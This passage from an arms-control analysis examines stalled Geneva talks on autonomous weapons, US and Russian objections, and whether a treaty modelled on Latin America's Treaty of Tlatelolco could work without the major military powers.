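Accounts differ on how to divide the blame. Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering and said the American delegates had looked for a statement everyone could accept. The Guardian also listed South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. Russia's obstruction was the most visible, and it probably spared several other governments from having to object.

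### What the consensus rule changed

On 29 October, 163 of the 177 states that cast a vote in the First Committee, about 92 per cent, supported negotiations. The five opponents could not block the outcome. Just over three weeks later in Geneva, one of the five refused to accept the word "negotiate", and it was removed.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the two meetings were deciding slightly different questions. The 163 states called for negotiations on "an instrument" without specifying that it should be binding, and at least 33 of them are not on the campaign's list of 130 governments that favour a binding treaty. The Geneva mandate fell short of that resolution in little more than the call to negotiate. It fell further short of Schialer's draft, which most of the conference had supported and which included both negotiations and a commitment to a protocol. The consensus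 rule did its greatest damage to that draft, by forcing a majority that wanted binding rules to bargain away its own proposal overnight.

The rule also affects which countries can take part. On the final day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair to protest that several non-member countries had been excluded from the negotiations. Most Caribbean states are not members of the CCW either. They can vote in New York for it to negotiate, but they have no say in whether it does and would have none over the text.

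In public, the region's delegations reacted with more weariness than anger. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer. "Diplomats are very slow." He did not propose leaving the CCW in the remarks the Associated Press quoted. The reported calls to leave came from campaigners, including Løvold, who concluded that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules "elsewhere".

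The new mandate makes it harder, at least for a while, to propose moving the talks to New York. Brazil, Mexico, Panama and the region's other CCW parties joined the consensus on 21 November. A government that wanted to move the talks before 2028 would have to persuade them to abandon, or at least duplicate, a process they had just accepted.

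## Is a treaty worth having without the major military powers?

Governments that gave up on the Geneva talks would probably have to accept a treaty without the United States and Russia. Its value would then depend on what it did for its members and whether it changed other states' behaviour. Latin America has some experience with such treaties, because its nuclear-weapon-free zone also began without several of the most important states.

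### The American and Russian objections

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States argued that the laws of war already contain the prohibitions and regulations needed for autonomous weapons. Whoever uses such a weapon must still distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, and these duties fall on people, not machines. The United States therefore argued that states should work out how the existing rules apply before deciding whether any gaps remain.

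The US government also warned that new bans could be "counterproductive from a humanitarian perspective", because armed forces denied more precise weapons would keep using cruder ones. Its examples included Phalanx and the Patriot air-defence system. The two-part approach would leave such defences lawful, so these examples are weak evidence against it. The argument is stronger against a ban on weapons that target people, since an accurate weapon of this kind might kill fewer bystanders than an artillery shell. That depends on whether its sensors can tell a fighter from a civilian or a surrendering soldier, and the ICRC doubts that they can.

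Russia is blunter. Its delegate said in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that international law "does not need to be modernized or adapted" for these weapons, and he opposed "artificial prohibitions". He added that the weapons can outperform human operators and make fewer errors. Neither Russia nor the United States had changed its position by 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026) in March and The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) in November.

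American officials have preferred voluntary rules. Truthout's *Biden Administration Rejects Calls for Ban on Killer Robots* quotes one who wanted a "non-binding code of conduct", and the US-led political declaration on military AI had more than 50 endorsing states by May 2024. Governments can revise guidelines without a new round of ratifications, which is useful when a technical definition may soon be out of date, but they can also drop them just as easily. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one a year later (Klare 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In its *Explanation of vote*, the US delegation promised to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution was not the one on autonomous weapons, but the tone is much harsher than that of the 2024 US submission,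 which had called treaty negotiations premature.

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has a similar weakness. The US government concedes that an operator who reflexively approves every strike exercises little judgment. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, and warns that a flexible standard can be reduced to nominal oversight in a long, intense war. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, but operators of one would face much the same pressure.

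The main objection is that a treaty without the states that produce autonomous weapons would not restrain the countries whose weapons matter most. Russia and the United States put this less bluntly in the statements quoted here. Russia praises the expert group for including "all key States" that develop the technology. The United States warns that talks without all interested states, or without consensus, could lead to "fragmentation". A State Department spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that negotiating a binding instrument amid such fundamental differences "is likely to fail".

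The strongest form of the objection is that the members would mostly be states with no such weapons to give up, while the producers kept making them. Docherty and Wareham, writing in Just Security, named ten states investing heavily in military AI and autonomous weapons, none of them Latin American or Caribbean. Members might also lose influence in Geneva, the one forum where they can press the producers directly. And a state that accepted limits its enemy had not could be at a disadvantage in a war. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States has made this point in every intervention in the expert group.

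### What supporters expect a treaty to change

Stop Killer Robots (2026) accepts that some states may not join a treaty and wants the rest to go ahead without them, to protect international law. Campaigners expect the treaty to have effects beyond the states that join it.

If most governments outlaw a weapon, the stigma may make using it politically damaging even for states that the law does not bind. The landmine and cluster munition treaties also forbid members to help anyone else carry out banned activities, and a similar clause would restrict companies in member states that sell sensors or software to a foreign manufacturer. Banks would have a legal definition of what not to finance. Members and non-members that fight together would have to plan around the ban.

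A treaty could also protect states that cannot match the technology. If neighbours accepted the same limits, they could avoid a local arms race even if no outside power joined. An outside power could still use autonomous weapons against them.

Finally, governments change, and a treaty that already exists is easier to join than one that nobody has written.

### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

Costa Rica proposed regional limits on nuclear arms in 1958, according to *Tlatelolco Treaty*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Brazil suggested a nuclear-weapon-free zone at the UN in mid-1962. That October, during the Cuban missile crisis, Brazil submitted a draft resolution with support from Bolivia, Chile and Ecuador. Cuba wanted the zone to include Puerto Rico and the Panama Canal Zone, and it wanted foreign bases such as Guantánamo to close. The General Assembly did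 not vote on the draft that year.

The idea predated the crisis, which made it more urgent. In April 1963 the presidents of those four countries and Mexico announced they were ready to sign an agreement. Atomic Archive's *Latin America Nuclear Free Zone Treaty (1967)*, which reproduces a State Department history, describes years of argument over boundaries, the transit of weapons and inspections. The treaty opened for signature on 14 February 1967 at Tlatelolco, a district of Mexico City.

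Under Article 1, members may not test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or let anyone else store or deploy them on their territory. OPANAL's *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (2002) contains the amended text. Two protocols extend the arrangement to outsiders:

- Protocol I is for states with territories inside the zone, which must keep those territories free of nuclear weapons.
- Protocol II is for the nuclear powers, which promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

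The members set up an agency, OPANAL, to supervise compliance, and they report to it twice a year that nothing prohibited has happened on their territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to their nuclear activities, checking that material has not gone into weapons, and can carry out special inspections. OPANAL's General Conference reports serious violations to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

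The clause on entry into force, now Article 29, is the most useful part of the treaty here. By default, the treaty would take effect only when every eligible state in the region had ratified it, every outside power had ratified the relevant protocol, and members had concluded their safeguards agreements. A single state could have blocked it indefinitely by staying out, but each state could also waive these conditions and bring the treaty into force for itself at once. By 25 April 1969 eleven had done so, enough to set up the agency, according to FAS's *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America*. The State Department history dates entry into force a year earlier, probably because the treaty already applied among the first states to use the waiver.

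The other dates come from the Dutch Treaty Database's pages on the *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* and the *Additional Protocol II to the Convention for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*.

| State | Commitment | Ratified | In force for that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Treaty | 18 January 1994 | 18 January 1994 |
| Brazil | Treaty | 29 January 1968 | 30 May 1994 |
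| Chile | Treaty | 9 October 1974 | 18 January 1994 |
| Cuba | Treaty | 23 October 2002 | 23 October 2002 |
| United Kingdom | Protocols I and II | 11 December 1969 | Same day |
| Netherlands | Protocol I | 26 July 1971 | Same day |
| United States | Protocol II | 12 May 1971 | Same day |
| United States | Protocol I | 23 November 1981 | Same day |
| France | Protocol II | 22 March 1974 | Same day |
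| France | Protocol I | 24 August 1992 | Same day |
| China | Protocol II | 2 June 1974 | Same day |
| Soviet Union | Protocol II | 8 January 1979 | Same day |

Argentina and Brazil had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes in 1967, as FAS's *1995 Review and Extension Conference* notes. For 25 years the treaty did not bind the two members most able to build a bomb. They accepted its terms after both had returned to civilian rule, they had begun inspecting each other's facilities through a joint agency, and the treaty had been amended. Those changes probably did more than the treaty itself to persuade them, but the waiver had kept the treaty in force until they were ready.

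### Why the nuclear powers signed, and on what terms

The American decision to ratify Protocol II offers some support for the idea that concern for reputation can lead a major power to join. Officials who recommended ratification expected it to have a good effect on public opinion at home and abroad, according to papers in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976*. They also saw a chance to exploit Soviet unwillingness to promise not to deploy nuclear weapons in Latin America. The Soviet Union ratified the protocol eight years after the United States did.

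The powers did not accept the zone fully on its members' terms. Protocol II allows no reservations, so they attached declarations on how they understood it. The American declaration, included in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971), asserts that each member may still let non-members carry nuclear weapons through its territory. It also treats a member that attacks with a nuclear-armed state's help as breaching its own obligations, so the United States could argue that its promise not to use nuclear weapons no longer applied. OPANAL (2026) was still asking France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to revise or withdraw such declarations.

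### How far the precedent carries over

The region's nuclear institutions do not appear to have taken up the issue of autonomous weapons. In 2014 the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States (CELAC) proclaimed the region a "Zone of Peace", based on the Treaty of Tlatelolco and international law. Its leaders reaffirmed this in CELAC's *Special Declaration on Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a month before the Belén conference, but did not mention autonomous weapons. OPANAL's 33 members did not mention them in their 2026 communiqué either. CARICOM's 2023 speech to the First Committee covered both nuclear and autonomous weapons but did not connect them.

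Tlatelolco's design would suit a treaty on autonomous weapons quite well. Governments could let the new treaty take effect state by state and leave protocols open for powers that are not ready to join. They could also copy Tlatelolco's twice-yearly declarations, which require no new technology.

The politics are much less favourable for a treaty on autonomous weapons than they were for the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone. The United States supported the zone from the start, partly because it did not disturb existing security arrangements, and the General Assembly endorsed the finished treaty by 82 votes to none, with 28 abstentions. Latin American states were asking the nuclear powers to keep nuclear weapons out of a region where they had limited need for them, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would require military powers to change how they fight everywhere. A regional protocol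 would be a smaller request, but outside powers would still have to promise not to use autonomous weapons in the region.

Verification is also harder than for nuclear weapons, which need uranium or plutonium that inspectors can measure and account for. An autonomous drone may look identical to one whose operator must approve each strike, and the difference may be in software that a technician can change after inspectors leave. Inspectors could examine test results and stored records of past strikes, in line with Costa Rica's demand that every action be traceable to a person. If the owner shared honest records, they might show how a weapon had behaved, but not how it would behave after the next software update.

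Even without the largest powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrain some real capabilities, which gives it one advantage over the nuclear-weapon-free zone. Most of the zone's members could not have built a bomb in 1967, whereas many more states could assemble a simple autonomous weapon today from a commercial drone and available software. The treaty could also restrain these capabilities before its members had invested much in them.

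### Landmines, cluster munitions and the nuclear ban

The 1997 landmine treaty is the best evidence that a weapons ban can work without the major powers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States never joined, but it hardly used anti-personnel mines for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. That may be partly because its commanders had little need for them. In November 2024, the United States agreed to supply anti-personnel mines to Ukraine.

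A treaty can affect arms suppliers even in countries that haven't joined it. The American company Textron announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, although the United States was outside the 2008 treaty banning them. Orders had fallen, and political opposition had made export approvals difficult. But large stocks remained, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2023. Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the treaty, distanced themselves from the decision but did not stop it.

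Recent withdrawals from other weapons treaties support the opponents' case. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five border Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, and all cited the threat from Russia as their reason. Ukraine, already at war, declared in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty. A ban that does not bind a dangerous neighbour may lose members when they think they need the weapon. Latin American states have no comparable neighbour with a large mined frontier, so they are probably less likely to leave. The risk would be higher among European supporters, which a global treaty also needs.

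The nuclear ban treaty is the most difficult precedent for supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty without the major military powers. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican ambassador, chaired the negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the text, and it entered into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and OPANAL's members were still demanding in 2026 that those states stop modernising their arsenals. Latin America and the Caribbean has more parties to the ban than any other region, but Argentina never signed it, and Brazil had signed but not ratified it by mid-2025.

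Brazil has been a leader in the CCW talks in Geneva, but it might not follow the same coalition into independent negotiations. It has produced cluster munitions, stayed outside the 2008 treaty banning them, and objected to negotiating that treaty outside the UN framework. Without Brazil, a treaty on autonomous weapons would lack the region's largest military and one of its few substantial arms industries.

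### What the region would give up

For now, Latin American and Caribbean states seem likely to give up little military capability by joining a treaty. Brazil's air force uses Israeli-built Hermes drones for surveillance, and people control them from the ground. Venezuela displayed armed drones based on an Iranian design in 2022, but armed drones are not necessarily autonomous. Chile bought two frigates from Australia that carry Phalanx guns, which it could keep under the treaty that most supporters want.

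A treaty could become harder for the region's governments to accept. Armed groups in Colombia already attack soldiers and police with cheap, remotely piloted drones. A government facing many drones at once may want a defence that fires automatically, and the treaty's supporters would have to write its conditions to allow one. Shooting down drones near a town could endanger civilians, so these systems would still need limits on where and when they could fire. Giving up autonomous weapons that target people would be easier while few of the region's armed forces depend on them.

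Ronald Sanders, the Antiguan ambassador who spoke in Port of Spain in 2023, argued in The Voice, a St Lucian newspaper, that Caribbean states "need not, and should not, wait for global consensus". He wanted them to pass strict laws together and set a precedent for others. Such laws would be quicker than a treaty and would give police and customs officers something to enforce. But each parliament could repeal its own law, and outside powers would have promised nothing. A regional treaty modelled on Tlatelolco could add a lasting commitment and a protocol for outside powers, and it could start without a reluctant government such as Argentina's.

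### Evidence that would separate the two cases

An American or Russian refusal to sign would do little to settle the question, because supporters and opponents both expect it. The behaviour of companies, allies and armed forces outside the treaty would be more informative. Supporters would have a much stronger case if a manufacturer in a non-member state cancelled a weapon designed to hunt people and cited the treaty, or if a non-member changed its plans because allies refused to operate alongside such weapons. If members kept buying from the same manufacturers and joining the same operations, opponents would seem to be right.

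The treaty's value would also depend on whether states able to build these weapons joined, and whether they stayed in when a neighbour deployed them. It would be worth less if almost all its members had no such programmes, or if several withdrew at the first serious threat.

The voluntary alternative should also be tested. States that endorsed the American-led declaration could publish how they test their weapons and what they change after a failure. If they followed the guidelines in a war even when doing so put them at a disadvantage, the argument for a binding treaty would be weaker. These results could come within a few years. It would take longer to judge whether states that first stay outside a treaty later join it, since Brazil was not bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco until 26 years after ratifying it.
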